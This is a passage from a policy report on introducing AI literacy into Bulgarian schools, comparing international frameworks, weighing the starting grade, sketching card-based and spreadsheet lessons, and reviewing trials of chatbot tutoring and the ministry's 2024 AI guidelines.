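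| AI system design | Problem scoping | Architecture design | Iteration and feedback loops |

In each row, pupils progress from understanding to applying to creating. In ethics, for example, a class might first learn why fairness matters in AI, then develop safe habits for using it, and finally build ethical principles into its own system. As in the AILit Framework, the levels describe depth and do not correspond to school years. UNESCO's age limit for generative AI comes from separate guidance.

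The framework is more technical than AILit. Half of its dimensions concern techniques or system design, and its middle level includes "architecture design", which means planning how the parts of an AI system fit together. This would suit upper secondary pupils in Bulgaria who specialise in software and hardware, but it would be demanding for other pupils.

VietNamNet's *Vietnam considers integrating AI education into school curriculum* describes a national plan with four themes: human-centred thinking, ethics, technology and applications, and system design. These themes match UNESCO's dimensions almost word for word. A ministry can evidently adopt the headings as they are, but it still has to write the content for each age group.

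The two international frameworks also treat ethics differently. In UNESCO's grid, ethics has its own row, so a ministry that copies the grid cannot easily leave it out. The Commission and the OECD spread ethics across all four domains on the grounds that people's choices shape every AI system. This fits better with teaching AI across subjects, but each teacher may assume that a colleague has covered ethics. Bulgaria could avoid that by assigning an ethics outcome to at least one subject at each stage.

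| | AILit Framework | UNESCO's framework | Bulgarian draft framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 19 competences in 4 domains | 12 competences in 4 dimensions | AI literacy in schools; competence areas unknown |
| Age levels | Basic, intermediate and advanced, with no set ages | Understand, apply and create, with no set ages | Unknown; the draft amendment covers grades 3 to 12 |
| Technical depth | Moderate; building or changing systems comes last | High; system design is a full dimension | Unknown |
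| Ethics | Part of every domain | A separate dimension | Unknown; the 2024 guidelines cover principles and prohibited uses |
| Measurability | Mixed; scenarios give teachers tasks to observe | Needs detailed national outcomes | Unknown |

### Checking an AI answer

The framework's third competence under "Engage with AI" is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". At the basic level, pupils understand why they should check an output and recognise how to do it. At the intermediate level, they check it against trusted sources and the needs of the task. At the advanced level, they also justify their decision.

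The AILit Framework website illustrates this with classroom scenarios. Beginners compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. Later, small groups plan a visitor's day in their home town. The teacher hands out AI recommendations for restaurants, and pupils look for places that have closed or never existed. At the advanced level, pupils check several AI accounts of a historical event against primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

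A child who cannot divide has no way of spotting a mistake in a chatbot's division, so telling the child to "think critically" is of little use. In the maths exercise, the teacher's method gives the child something to check the answer against. Even so, pupils can only judge AI answers on subjects they have begun to learn or can look up in a source they understand, which limits what a school can expect.

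None of UNESCO's twelve competences is about checking an AI's answer. The skill would fall somewhere between human agency, safe and responsible use, and application skills. An official using UNESCO's grid would have to write their own learning outcome, perhaps one in which a pupil explains why AI can be wrong and then checks an answer.

The wording in the Bulgarian draft framework is unknown. The closest public phrase is "checking facts", from the ombudsman's list of what pupils need. Unlike the AILit version, it leaves out deciding what to do with a doubtful answer. A pupil may confirm every fact in a chatbot's summary and still have good reason to reject it, for example because it omits important information.

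### How AI works, how to use it and how to judge it

The frameworks combine three kinds of teaching that must share the same class hours. Digital Promise (2024) separates them most clearly, listing "understand", "evaluate" and "use" as ways of engaging with AI. Members of the AILit expert group argue for each in the comments introducing the domains.

Cathy Adams of the University of Alberta argues that simple explorations of how AI works help pupils see that they can shape technology. Such knowledge also lasts longer than familiarity with a product, and a pupil who understands why chatbots make mistakes can apply that to any company's chatbot. This gives the pupil a general reason to doubt a chatbot's answers, but not a way to check whether a particular date is right. Bulgaria has also long worried about a shortage of informatics teachers to explain the technology.

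Victor Lee of Stanford University argues for using AI, comparing a well-used language model to an improvisation partner who helps people produce more ideas. Pupils also use AI whether or not schools teach it. In a 2025 survey by Google and the agency Livity, which the OECD and European Union cite, 88 per cent of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools for learning or creative tasks at least a few times a week. The Commission's figure for teenagers who use AI is lower, at 68 per cent.

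Pupils' high use of AI is a reason to teach them about it, but not necessarily to teach them to use it more. The OECD and the Commission warn that pupils who use AI may hand in better work, or seem to master a concept sooner, without any lasting gain in learning. They also cite research on "metacognitive laziness", in which pupils leave the thinking to the tool and regulate their own learning less. Lessons in writing chatbot prompts could make this worse and would go out of date as the tools changed.

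Kari Kivinen of the European Intellectual Property Observatory puts judgement first. He says engaging with AI takes critical thinking, media literacy and the ability to challenge its outputs, as well as digital skills. Teachers of history, literature and science can teach such judgement with printed examples, and it is close to what the ombudsman asked for. However, pupils who learn only that "AI makes mistakes", without any technical knowledge, may distrust a correct answer as readily as a false one.

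Judgement is the best main emphasis for outcomes that every Bulgarian pupil must meet, because it needs the least equipment and fits into the most subjects. A few lessons on how AI works, such as the rubbish-sorting exercise, would show pupils why they make these checks. Using AI directly can support both, but it is the weakest basis for a national requirement because it depends most on particular products.

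### Outcomes too vague to teach

Frameworks of this kind are often criticised because teachers can't tell what they require, and parts of the AILit Framework deserve that criticism. One basic expectation is for pupils to recognise that ethical AI use "depends on a number of factors", which they could arguably meet just by agreeing with the statement. The outcomes in Bulgaria's computer modelling curriculum are far more exact. For example, pupils have to assemble a working loop, and if the loop doesn't work, the character on the screen stops in the wrong place.

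TeachAI (2025), a network that promotes AI literacy in schools, announced that the framework would contain "measurable competencies". The final version only partly does. Some competencies use verbs such as "verify", "compare" and "justify", which describe something a teacher can observe. Others use "know", "understand" and "recognise", so teachers must decide for themselves what counts as evidence. Most of these weaker verbs are at the basic level, which primary teachers are most likely to use.

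China's education ministry cited unclear AI literacy goals as a reason for the school framework it released on 30 November 2026. The framework has twelve indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026). However, values are hard to measure in both China and Bulgaria, even when a framework lists them as indicators.

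In the framework's defence, it has to work in many countries and subjects, and no short sentence could cover them all and still be specific enough to test. The scenarios supply much of the missing detail, and national officials can use them to write the outcomes, as long as they don't copy only the general sentence into law. The newspaper *Duma* reported on 5 November 2026 that the European Commission would develop guidance on assessing AI literacy, which the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science could use when it writes or revises its own outcomes.

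Outcomes that are too detailed can become outdated. If the ministry had written an outcome in 2023 about recognising AI pictures by their misshapen hands, better image generators would soon have made it useless. A more durable outcome for the end of grade 4 might be "finds and corrects a mistake in an AI tool's answer, using a method learned in class". A teacher could test this on paper with one incorrectly solved division problem, and the outcome would still make sense after the tool had changed.

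## Choosing the starting grade

The ministry has to choose one age at which children begin to learn about AI and another at which they begin to use generative AI themselves. The first can be years lower than the second, because children can learn about AI without using it. A fourth-grader, for example, can correct a wrong division problem on paper without opening a chatbot. Under the ministry's draft, AI would start in third grade. Parents who hear this may picture nine-year-olds typing questions into ChatGPT, when the lesson might only involve sorting picture cards.

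A middle course is for the teacher to put a chatbot on the classroom screen, type in a question the class has agreed on and ask the children what is wrong with the answer. They see how the system behaves without needing accounts or having private conversations with it.

PP's bill calls for the use of AI from first grade, without distinguishing the age at which children should learn about AI from the age at which they should use it. A member of parliament could reasonably support lessons about AI in first grade and still oppose letting first-graders use it.

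### UNESCO's minimum age of 13

UNESCO addressed the second choice in its 2023 guidance on generative AI in education and research. It recommended that governments set a minimum age of 13 or higher for independent conversations with generative AI. UNESCO argued that companies had designed most of these tools for adults, and that children who used them might encounter unsuitable content or manipulation. It left countries to debate whether the limit should be above 13. The recommendation does not bind Bulgaria, and data-protection law has its own age limits for consent.

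Most Bulgarian children turn 13 in the year they enter grade 7, so a teacher can't count on a whole class being 13 until about halfway through that grade. A school that followed UNESCO's minimum age of 13 would therefore keep pupils from using chatbots on their own in grades 1 to 4 and, in practice, in grades 5 and 6.

It is less clear whether the limit covers supervised use. When UNESCO announced the guidance, it described 13 as the age limit for AI tools in the classroom, which would rule out a ten-year-old typing a prompt even with a teacher alongside. The guidance itself refers to independent conversations, so it could allow supervised ones. The ministry would be safest letting only the teacher operate the chatbot in the primary grades. Lessons with cards or printed examples don't use AI tools, so UNESCO's limit is not an argument against teaching younger children about AI.

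### The case for starting at six or seven

Many children encounter AI before they start school, through voice assistants, video recommendations and learning games that adapt to them. They also form ideas about it, some of them wrong. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) reviews earlier research in which children aged three to eight did not consistently distinguish human minds from those of conversational AI. Children aged six to ten tended to know what AI could do, but often judged a machine intelligent because it was fast or responded to them.

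Children don't reliably grow out of such ideas. According to the same review, older children do not always understand the workings of AI better than younger ones. In research it cites, children were less sceptical of AI's abilities in cultures where AI assistants were a bigger part of daily life. If familiarity makes children more trusting, starting later could make a teacher's job harder.

Studies disagree, however, on whether children see AI as humanlike. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025), a review of the risks chatbots pose to children, reports that those aged 6 to 12 do, and that they wrongly credit it with emotions and consciousness. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* cites studies in which children aged 5 to 12 saw generative AI more as a tool for producing content than as something with human emotions. The type of system may explain part of the difference, since a program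 that draws pictures on request seems less like a person than one that holds a conversation. Teachers would do well to find out what their pupils believe about AI before correcting them.

Another reason to start early is that children learn different amounts about AI at home. A child whose mother explains why the smart speaker misunderstood a question has already learned something about AI, while a classmate may have the speaker without the explanation, or neither. Georgi Valchev of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science said in July 2026 that educational inequality was a fundamental problem and was worsening in a number of regions. Compulsory lessons would at least give every child the same introduction to AI.

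These are good reasons to teach children about AI in primary school, but the choice in Bulgaria is mainly between first grade and third. A six-year-old's mistaken belief shows that she needs teaching at some point, but not that a lesson at seven would work better than the same lesson at nine. First-grade teachers don't have to wait for a learning outcome in Ordinance No. 5 to explain that a voice assistant isn't alive.

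### What children learned in classroom studies

The study closest to Bulgaria's draft, *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed* (Erbaş and Topçubaşı, 2026), involved 93 third-grade pupils in four existing classes. For eight weeks, 46 of them solved design problems with LEGO while the other 47 had their usual Life Studies lessons. The researchers tested both groups before and after on AI literacy and computational thinking, which means working through a problem in steps that a computer could follow.

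The researchers were especially interested in whether pupils could tell machine learning from a machine that follows fixed rules. Pupils also had to reason about training data, a model's mistakes and the choice of technology for a task. After allowing for scores on the first test, the researchers reported a statistically significant difference for the LEGO group. The study included only four classes, so differences between the teachers could account for some of that result. The comparison group had no AI lessons, so a ministry also can't use the study to judge whether LEGO works better than cards and paper.

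*A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (Carrisi, Marras and Vergallo, 2025) describes a shorter course taught mostly with cards and paper. The students were 31 fifth-graders from two classes, older than most children in Bulgaria's primary stage. A university mathematics professor taught both classes together in three two-hour sessions, and a fourth session was for tests and feedback.

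The plan's first session included an online activity in which children train a program to recognise fish. If they label an apple as a fish, the program learns the mistake. The next session needed no computer. Pupils looked for features shared by a family of cartoon monsters, made a rule for which monsters belonged to it and tried the rule on monsters they hadn't seen. A rule can fit every known example and still fail on new ones, a problem engineers call overfitting.

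In the third session, pupils sorted poisonous and harmless mushrooms by cap colour, gills and stem. They then recorded their rules in a table, overlapping circles and a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. They walked through a decision tree laid out on the floor while classmates checked their route. The class also discussed how a sorter can go wrong by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger.

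Carrisi and colleagues reported that pupils got better at using AI terms, describing features, reasoning logically and evaluating. The evidence is thin because only 23 children completed the final test, there was no comparison group, and just one of the seven exercises repeated a task from the first day. The test came at the end of the course, so the results don't show what pupils remembered months later. An experienced professor may also have taught the material better than most class teachers could.

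Another limit matters because a nationally required outcome in Ordinance No. 5 would also apply to pupils with special educational needs. Eleven of the 31 pupils in the study had such needs, and nine of them took the final test, but the researchers did not have enough information about those needs to adapt the activities or analyse the results separately.

Evidence on still younger children is more general. *Shaping early childhood in the age of AI* draws on earlier research to argue that even four-year-olds can grasp basic AI concepts and use them creatively, and that early AI education supports skills such as putting steps in order. That makes a simple first-grade activity plausible. But a child can understand that a machine learns from examples without knowing when to doubt its answer, and teaching pupils when to doubt is the main goal of both the ombudsman and the AILit Framework. The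 evidence for making this a compulsory outcome is better for third grade than for first, though it comes from small studies.

### The case for waiting

Most first-graders are still learning to read, so a chatbot's written answers are of little use to them. Georgi Valchev has complained that even Bulgaria's textbooks use language that pupils don't understand. Spoken answers don't require reading, but they make the chatbot seem more like a person.

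In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent and with both together, then answered questions about what the chatbot and the parent could think, feel and perceive. They attributed richer mental lives to people than to the chatbot, but gave the chatbot fairly high ratings for knowing things and for being able to see or hear.

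The researchers also used light sensors on the head to measure activity in a part of the brain associated with thinking about other minds. Among children who believed more strongly that the chatbot could see or hear, activity was higher when they were alone with it and lower when a parent joined in. Children with higher activity in the chatbot-only session also tended to feel more scared at the end. These correlations don't prove that the chatbot frightened anyone or that a parent's presence prevented it. They do support caution about leaving young children alone with a chatbot, especially since a teacher with a whole class cannot sit beside each child.

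This trust is a reason to delay children's own use of chatbots, but also to teach them about AI sooner. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* warns that children are more vulnerable to harm when they don't know that a chatbot lacks real empathy or may not respond safely in a crisis. A teacher can explain these limits to children who have never used a chatbot.

Screen time is easier to deal with. Russia's consumer and public-health agency has limited computer use to 25 minutes per lesson, according to Kommersant's *Курс по ИИ станет обязательным для школьников 5–11-х классов* (2026) ("AI course to become compulsory for pupils in grades 5–11"). A similar limit in Bulgaria would hardly affect lessons like those with the monsters and mushrooms. It would matter more if the ministry interpreted AI literacy mainly as practice with AI tools.

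The crowded timetable is the strongest reason to wait, because even a lesson without screens takes time. Krasimir Valchev, then education minister, said that schools were short of hours in every subject, especially mathematics, chemistry and physics, according to BTA's *Main Reason for Student Dropouts is Lack of Bulgarian Language Skills*. First grade may soon become more crowded. In July 2026 the governing party, Progressive Bulgaria (PB), proposed starting compulsory lessons in "virtues and religions" in that grade, according to Sega's *ПБ предлага 1. клас да се повтаря при неусвоен български* (2026) ("PB proposes that pupils who have not mastered Bulgarian repeat first grade").

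Supporters of an early start can argue that sorting mushrooms with tables and diagrams teaches mathematics as well as AI. But the exercise takes time from arithmetic or reading unless it replaces something similar in the mathematics curriculum. Third grade has an advantage because the exercise could be part of computer modelling, though it would still displace something else there.

### The claim that nearly 40 per cent of first-graders have poor Bulgarian

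The "basic skills first" objection is that children should learn to read, write and count before they learn about AI. In August 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Ivo Hristov gave a figure relevant to this objection, though he was discussing language support, not AI. BNR's *Preparatory year to be introduced for students with poor command of Bulgarian* (2026) reports that he told BNT nearly 40 per cent of first-graders had a poor command of Bulgarian, which could undermine the rest of their education.

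Hristov introduced the figure with "It turns out", as if someone had measured it, but BNR's account names no test, sample or institution behind it. A standard national test is an unlikely source, because PB had proposed such tests less than three weeks earlier, for children starting and finishing kindergarten and some entering school. BNR also reported that the ministry was still consulting on a common set of tools for monitoring children's development before first grade. The figure may come from teachers' own assessments or a smaller survey, but until the government publishes a source, it is best treated as a politician's estimate.

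Older figures don't confirm it, because they concern children's mother tongue. An undated Novinite report quotes Sergey Ignatov, then education minister, as saying that 48 per cent of first-graders had a mother tongue other than Bulgarian. BNR's *Understandable language for everyone at school* cites unofficial statistics that put the share at 20 per cent of primary school pupils. A child who speaks Turkish or Romani at home may also speak excellent Bulgarian, and a child who speaks only Bulgarian may have a small vocabulary.

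If Hristov is right, about ten children in a class of 25 would struggle to follow a lesson in Bulgarian. They could not reliably judge a chatbot's fluent answer, and a worksheet full of terms such as "training data" would suit them little better. This is a strong argument against chatbots in first grade and against any AI learning outcome that depends on reading, and it would remain strong if the true share were only half as high.

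The argument is weaker against a few spoken or picture-based lessons. Krasimir Valchev earlier planned to test first-graders who did not speak Bulgarian and give them 200, 500 or 800 hours of language lessons. Vietnam's new AI course takes 12 lessons a year, so dropping a course of that size would free only about 6 per cent of the time needed for the smallest language package. Sorting cards could also let children practise naming colours and shapes and explaining a choice, although Carrisi and colleagues did not test whether their activities improved language.

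But the children who need the most help have the least time to spare. Schools should not take them out of Bulgarian lessons to learn about AI, and a teacher might reasonably skip an AI activity that half the class can't follow. If the outcome is set for the end of grade 4, a child can spend the first two years on language and still meet it. A compulsory first-grade outcome would give the teacher much less freedom to put language first.

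Parliament is already dealing with the language problem separately. On 2 December 2026, members approved at first reading a preparatory language class for children whose Bulgarian is not good enough, the news site Mediapool reported. Under PB's plan, children would attend the class before first grade and move up whatever their results, so first-grade teachers would still have some pupils with weak Bulgarian.

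### Starting grades in four other countries

Slovakia and Vietnam introduced AI lessons in primary school in 2026/27, while Croatia and Russia chose grade 5. Slovak pupils in grades 1 to 3 learn to recognise everyday technologies that use AI and to understand that machines learn from data. The Slovak Ministry of Education also expects them to write simple prompts under a teacher's guidance, which complies with UNESCO's limit only if that limit doesn't apply to supervised use. Schools must stress that AI has no human qualities and can't replace human relationships. The ministry placed AI in informatics and across other subjects instead of creating a new subject.

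Vietnam sets a minimum amount of time for AI teaching but lets schools choose whether to run separate modules or include the content in other subjects, VietNamNet reports. CARNET, Croatia's national academic and research network, created the country's curriculum, which 121 primary and 84 secondary schools used in 2025/26, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Više umjetne inteligencije u školama* ("More artificial intelligence in schools"). In Russia, Education Minister Sergey Kravtsov announced in October 2026 that a new course on AI and information security would become compulsory.

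| Country | First grade covered | Time | Compulsory | Voluntary or only planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | Grade 1, with outcomes for grades 1–3 together | Shared with existing subjects | Grades 1–9, from 2026/27 | Upper secondary schools planned from September 2027 |
| Vietnam | Grade 1 | 12 lessons a year in each grade | Core content, from 2026/27 | Extended content and clubs are voluntary |
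| Croatia | Grade 5 | 35 hours a year | None | Extracurricular in primary schools, optional in secondary |
| Russia | Grade 5 | No hours in Kravtsov's announcement | None yet | Trial in 2026/27; compulsory course for grades 5–11 planned from September 2027 |
| Bulgaria | Grade 3 in the ministry's draft | No separate hours announced | None confirmed | Draft covers grades 3–12 |

Croatia offers almost three times as many sessions a year as Vietnam, but only to pupils who choose the course in a school that offers it. Vietnam's sessions are compulsory for all pupils, so Vietnam is the more useful model for Bulgaria, which wants to reach every pupil. Twelve lessons a school year is about one every three weeks, enough for a course like that of Carrisi and colleagues with some time left for revision.

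None of these countries has evidence yet that its starting grade is the right one. In December 2026, Slovak and Vietnamese schools were a few months into their first year, and Russia had not begun compulsory teaching. Their decisions show that a ministry can require AI lessons in primary school, but not how much first-graders learn from them.

Bulgaria's draft is a reasonable compromise if third-graders start with lessons without screens and only the teacher uses a chatbot until pupils are older. The case for a compulsory start in first grade is not yet strong enough. Georgi Valchev has said that new curricula should be ready by 2029, which leaves time to try picture-based lessons in first grade, including in classes where many children are still learning Bulgarian.

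## Turning the outcomes into lessons, homework rules and assessment

After the minister adds an outcome to Ordinance No. 5, officials have to write it into a subject curriculum and find lesson time for it. Authors then produce materials, schools decide how much pupils may use AI in their work, and teachers judge what the class has learned. Public accounts of the ministry's draft do not quote its outcomes, so this section illustrates the steps with an invented but plausible one for the end of grade 4: "works out a sorting rule from labelled examples, tests it on new ones and explains a mistake it makes".

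### Finding the lessons

Computer modelling is the obvious subject for this outcome. It has about one lesson a week, or a little over thirty a year in grade 3, and the ministry recommends that new material fill no more than half of them. A three-lesson topic on AI would take up nearly a fifth of the lessons for new material, so it would displace some of the coding.

Officials could reduce the extra lesson time by using grade 4 as well, when pupils already learn to put conditions into their programs. Third-graders could use cards to work out a condition such as "if it flies, it is a bird", then build it from blocks the next year as practice in that topic.

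Three lessons hardly justify a new textbook, and printable cards and a two-page guide would reach teachers sooner than a revised textbook. The ministry already has some usable material. The January 2024 draft of its guidelines on AI (МОН, 2024) includes a worksheet that ChatGPT wrote for a lesson on dividing by 5. One of the problems is to divide 25 by 3. The ministry remarks that a teacher can quickly correct this, but the teacher could also give the class the worksheet and ask them to find the faulty problem.

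### A separate subject or a share of several

A separate AI subject would have its own teacher, marks and place in the timetable, so a head could easily see whether the lessons took place. But the lessons would have to replace time in other subjects or make the school week longer. One lesson a week from grade 3 to grade 12 adds up to ten a week in a school with one class per grade. A ministry that can't find the time is likely to make the subject voluntary, as Croatia did, and many of the children who most need it would then not take it.

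Bulgaria leans towards spreading AI across existing subjects. In its guidelines, МОН advises school heads to discuss with their staff how to include AI in different subjects and grades, with teachers of those subjects working together. This approach suits teaching pupils to check an answer, because checking depends on knowing the subject.

The danger is that nobody is responsible, so nobody could say at the end of grade 7 which outcomes a class had covered. A literature teacher might spend one lesson on invented quotations and leave bias to the computing teacher, who spends the time teaching pupils to write prompts. Another teacher might use a chatbot to make a worksheet and count that as the AI lesson, although the pupils learned only what was on the worksheet.

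The ministry can prevent much of this by giving each outcome to one subject and letting other teachers add to it if they wish. An allocation might look like this:

| End of | Example of an outcome | Responsible subject |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | Works out a sorting rule from examples, tests it and explains a mistake | Computer modelling |
| Grade 7 | Compares an AI summary with the original text and finds what it leaves out | Bulgarian language and literature |
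| Grade 10 | Compares the mistakes an AI system makes about different groups of people | Mathematics |
| Grade 12 | Argues from evidence whether a public body should use a particular AI system | Civic education |

All pupils study these subjects, including those in grades 11 and 12 who do not specialise in computing. Teachers record the topic of each lesson in the class register, so a head could check once a term whether the AI lessons had been taught.

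### One lesson with labelled cards

A teacher can cover the grade 4 outcome in a single forty-minute lesson without a computer. The teacher makes thirteen cards, each about one animal, and writes on the front whether the animal flies and whether it lays eggs. The picture goes on the back, because children who can see a sparrow will use what they already know about birds. The eight training cards also show on the front whether the animal is a bird, while the five test cards show this only on the back.

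| Animals | Flies | Lays eggs | Bird | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, stork, owl, swallow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training |
| Dog, cat | No | No | No | Training |
| Tortoise, frog | No | Yes | No | Training |
| Eagle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test |
| Bat | Yes | No | No | Test |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes | Test |
| Butterfly | Yes | Yes | No | Test |
| Horse | No | No | No | Test |

The teacher spends five minutes explaining that each pair of pupils will play a machine that knows only what is on the front of the cards. For the next ten minutes, the pairs try out rules on the training cards and count the mistakes. The rule "If it lays eggs, it is a bird" gets the tortoise and the frog wrong, while "If it flies, it is a bird" gets every card right. Some pairs will write a rule that requires both facts, which also gets every card right. Each pair then has five minutes to write down its best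 rule and swap it with another pair, who check that they can follow it.

Testing takes eight minutes. The pairs predict an answer for each test card before turning it over. The flying rule, which got every training card right, gets only the eagle and the horse right. The rule that uses both facts also gets the bat right, but it fails on the penguin and the butterfly.

The class spends seven minutes working out why. Every bird on the training cards could fly, so the pupils had no reason to expect a penguin. The butterfly is harder because it shares both its facts with the sparrow, so no rule based on those facts can tell them apart, however many sparrows the class adds. When the teacher adds a third fact, "has feathers", to the cards, a new rule sorts all thirteen correctly. A careful teacher keeps back an ostrich and a bee to test that rule too, since the class has now seen all the other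 answers.

Pupils work alone for the last five minutes, because a teacher can miss a child who hasn't understood when that child has a strong partner. The teacher describes a machine trained to recognise fruit, with red apples, strawberries and cherries as examples of fruit and lettuce and broccoli as examples of other things. Each pupil writes down how the machine will probably label a green pear, and why. A good answer is "It will label it as not fruit, because all the fruit it was shown was red."

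| What the teacher looks at | Learned | Not yet |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Another pair can follow it and gets the same answers | "Birds look like birds" |
| The test | The pair keeps its rule until it has turned over every card | The pair changes a prediction after looking at the back |
| The answer about the pear | The pupil predicts the mistake and traces it to the examples | "The machine is stupid" |

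The pear question should count most, because the pupil has to apply the idea to something new. A child who finds writing hard can answer aloud. The teacher should also tell the class that a real system tries far more rules than a person could, and that many systems work directly from the picture, without a list of facts that somebody has chosen.

### The same idea in grade 10

By grade 10, pupils can replace the cards with a spreadsheet and ask who the mistakes harm. Suppose the teacher gives them invented records of 400 pupils, showing each one's absences, home area and whether they later left school. The example is relevant to pupils because МОН recommends using AI to find those at risk of dropping out. The class uses 200 records to choose the number of absences above which the system flags a pupil, then tests that threshold on the other 200.

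Of the 200 pupils in the test half, 20 left school. The system raised 30 alarms, 15 of them correct. It therefore missed five pupils who left and raised false alarms about 15 who stayed. It was right about 180 pupils, or 90 per cent. But a system that never raises an alarm would also be right about 180, because that is how many stayed. Pupils who work this out have reason to distrust a single accuracy figure in an advertisement.

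They then divide the false alarms by home area. The system wrongly flagged 12 of the 45 village pupils who stayed in school (27 per cent) and three of the 135 town pupils who stayed (2 per cent). Perhaps village children miss school when the bus can't get through the snow, but the records do not include the reason for an absence, just as the cards did not mention feathers.

The teacher would check whether each pupil had identified both kinds of mistake, compared the areas and given reasons for a recommendation. One pupil might want to record the reasons for absences. Another might keep the system but have a teacher talk to each family before the school does anything else. Either recommendation could earn full marks if it followed from the figures.

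### The lessons on sfi.mon.bg

Teachers can use ready-made materials from sfi.mon.bg, a free platform that the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science presented on 5 October 2026. It has more than 100 lessons, projects and other resources on AI and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They are for grades 3 to 12, the same range as the draft amendment, and include presentations, working files and teachers' guides. Teachers log in with their ministry or school email address.

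The materials come from two international programmes run by the American chip maker Intel. Skills for Innovation covers topics from robotics to media literacy and ecology. AI for Youth uses projects on data, language, computer vision and robotics. Intel's Bulgarian partner, the Centre for Creative Training, adapted the materials for local schools under a memorandum between Intel and the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science. The ministry had introduced them in 86 pilot schools before the launch.

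Teachers at the launch described how they had used the resources. Eleventh-graders at a language school in Sofia created digital scenes of the April Uprising of 1876 and studied microorganisms in water samples. Eighth- and ninth-graders at a vocational school in Pazardzhik combined philosophy, biology, mathematics and chemistry to make a handbook and an app on healthy calorie intake. In Plovdiv, pupils practised critical thinking in a project called "Fake news?", which was the closest of these projects to what the ombudsman wanted pupils to learn. The projects with a stated grade were all for older pupils, so they show little about how well the resources work in grade 3.

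Intel has a commercial interest in these lessons. It sells computer processors, including ones marketed for AI, and benefits if schools buy more of them or pupils grow up familiar with its name. Six Bulgarian schools are already official Intel "Skills for Innovation" schools. This doesn't make the lessons bad, and a company with engineers and money can produce better materials than an overworked teacher. But the ministry should check whether each lesson works on any maker's computer, and whether pupils ever conclude that a task doesn't need AI.

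An independent check matters more because the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science also relied on the software industry for its readiness survey. Parents and outside researchers may find it hard to examine the lessons because access is through teachers' accounts. Intel's programmes were not written for the Bulgarian outcomes, so if the amendment comes into force, somebody will have to match more than 100 resources to them.

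### What happens when pupils learn with AI

At the launch, Georgi Valchev said that AI should stimulate pupils' development and not offer ready answers. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly that difference in the best-known school experiment on the subject, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They randomly assigned whole classes, with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a high school in Turkey, to one of three ways of practising mathematics over four 90-minute sessions.

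The comparison classes had only their books and notes. Other classes also had "GPT Base", an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with instructions to give hints rather than the answer. Teachers also gave it correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem. After practising, all the pupils took a test without books or AI.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, scored 48 per cent higher than a comparison group with no chatbot, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the test that followed, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the comparison group, and the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the comparison group. Many of the GPT Base pupils had simply asked for the answer, and they did not notice that they had learned less.

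The result is strong evidence that good homework can hide poor learning, but it comes from one school over a few weeks. GPT-4 also got about half of the problems wrong when it had no solutions to work from. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its access to correct solutions, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such problems, but pupils could still copy from it, perhaps with even less reason to stop and think.

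Two later trials with more supervision had better results. In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) offered secondary pupils in Nigeria six weeks of teacher-guided after-school English sessions with a chatbot. Pupils chosen by lot for the sessions scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, a moderate gain that would move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The other pupils had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may be due to the additional teaching.

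In *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the British mathematics platform Eedi had human tutors check an AI tutor's messages before pupils saw them. The tutors approved about three quarters of them with little or no change. Pupils who had this help solved 66 per cent of the first problems on their next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. The trial involved only 165 pupils in five schools, and Google had an interest in a good result.

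| Trial | Pupils | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Grades 9–11, Turkey | Books and notes | 17% lower on a test without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot with hints | Grades 9–11, Turkey | Books and notes | No clear difference on the test |
| De Simone and colleagues | Secondary, Nigeria | No extra sessions | 0.23 standard deviations higher in English |
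| LearnLM and Eedi | Secondary, United Kingdom | Human tutor alone | 66% against 61% on new problems |

None of these trials involved primary pupils. Only the Nigerian one tested what pupils knew about AI, in an assessment that also covered English and digital skills. The results support letting older pupils practise with a tool that gives hints, preferably with a teacher nearby. They also give teachers a reason to test what pupils can do alone before trusting consistently excellent homework.

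### Rules for schoolwork

The ministry's 2024 guidelines are the main national advice on what pupils may do with AI, but heads are not required to follow them. More than 40 experts took part in Galin Tsokov's working group, according to BNR's *Working group at Ministry of Education and Culture to support digitization*. Better Internet for Kids records that the ministry asked heads in particular to apply the guidelines, because many decisions about AI would depend on heads.

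The education ministry (МОН) sets out seven principles. AI should help all pupils reach their educational goals, and its use must comply with the law. Teachers and pupils should improve their skills, and schools should introduce AI tools in a balanced way. Pupils must learn to say openly when they have used AI, and they are responsible if they don't. People make the final decisions, including about marks. Schools should keep reviewing AI's effects.

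The duty to acknowledge AI use is the closest thing to a homework rule, and PP's later bill would have put a similar duty into law. But the guidelines don't specify what pupils have to declare or what happens if they don't. Using AI to correct a comma could therefore count as the same offence as using it to write a whole essay, or neither could count as an offence.

Some of the technical advice is also out of date. The guidelines state that users control AI systems completely and that there is no danger of autonomy, which is hard to defend now that AI agents carry out long series of steps after a single instruction. They also suggest that the more often a teacher corrects ChatGPT, the more correctly it will write. A correction usually helps within the same conversation, but it doesn't immediately retrain the model. The ministry should fix such errors before it bases lessons on the guidelines.

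In September 2026, *Standart* published remarks by Professor Georgi Valchev, Bulgaria's Minister of Education and Science, under a headline about new school rules. As minister, he could propose or issue binding rules, but it is not established what he said about the new ones that day.

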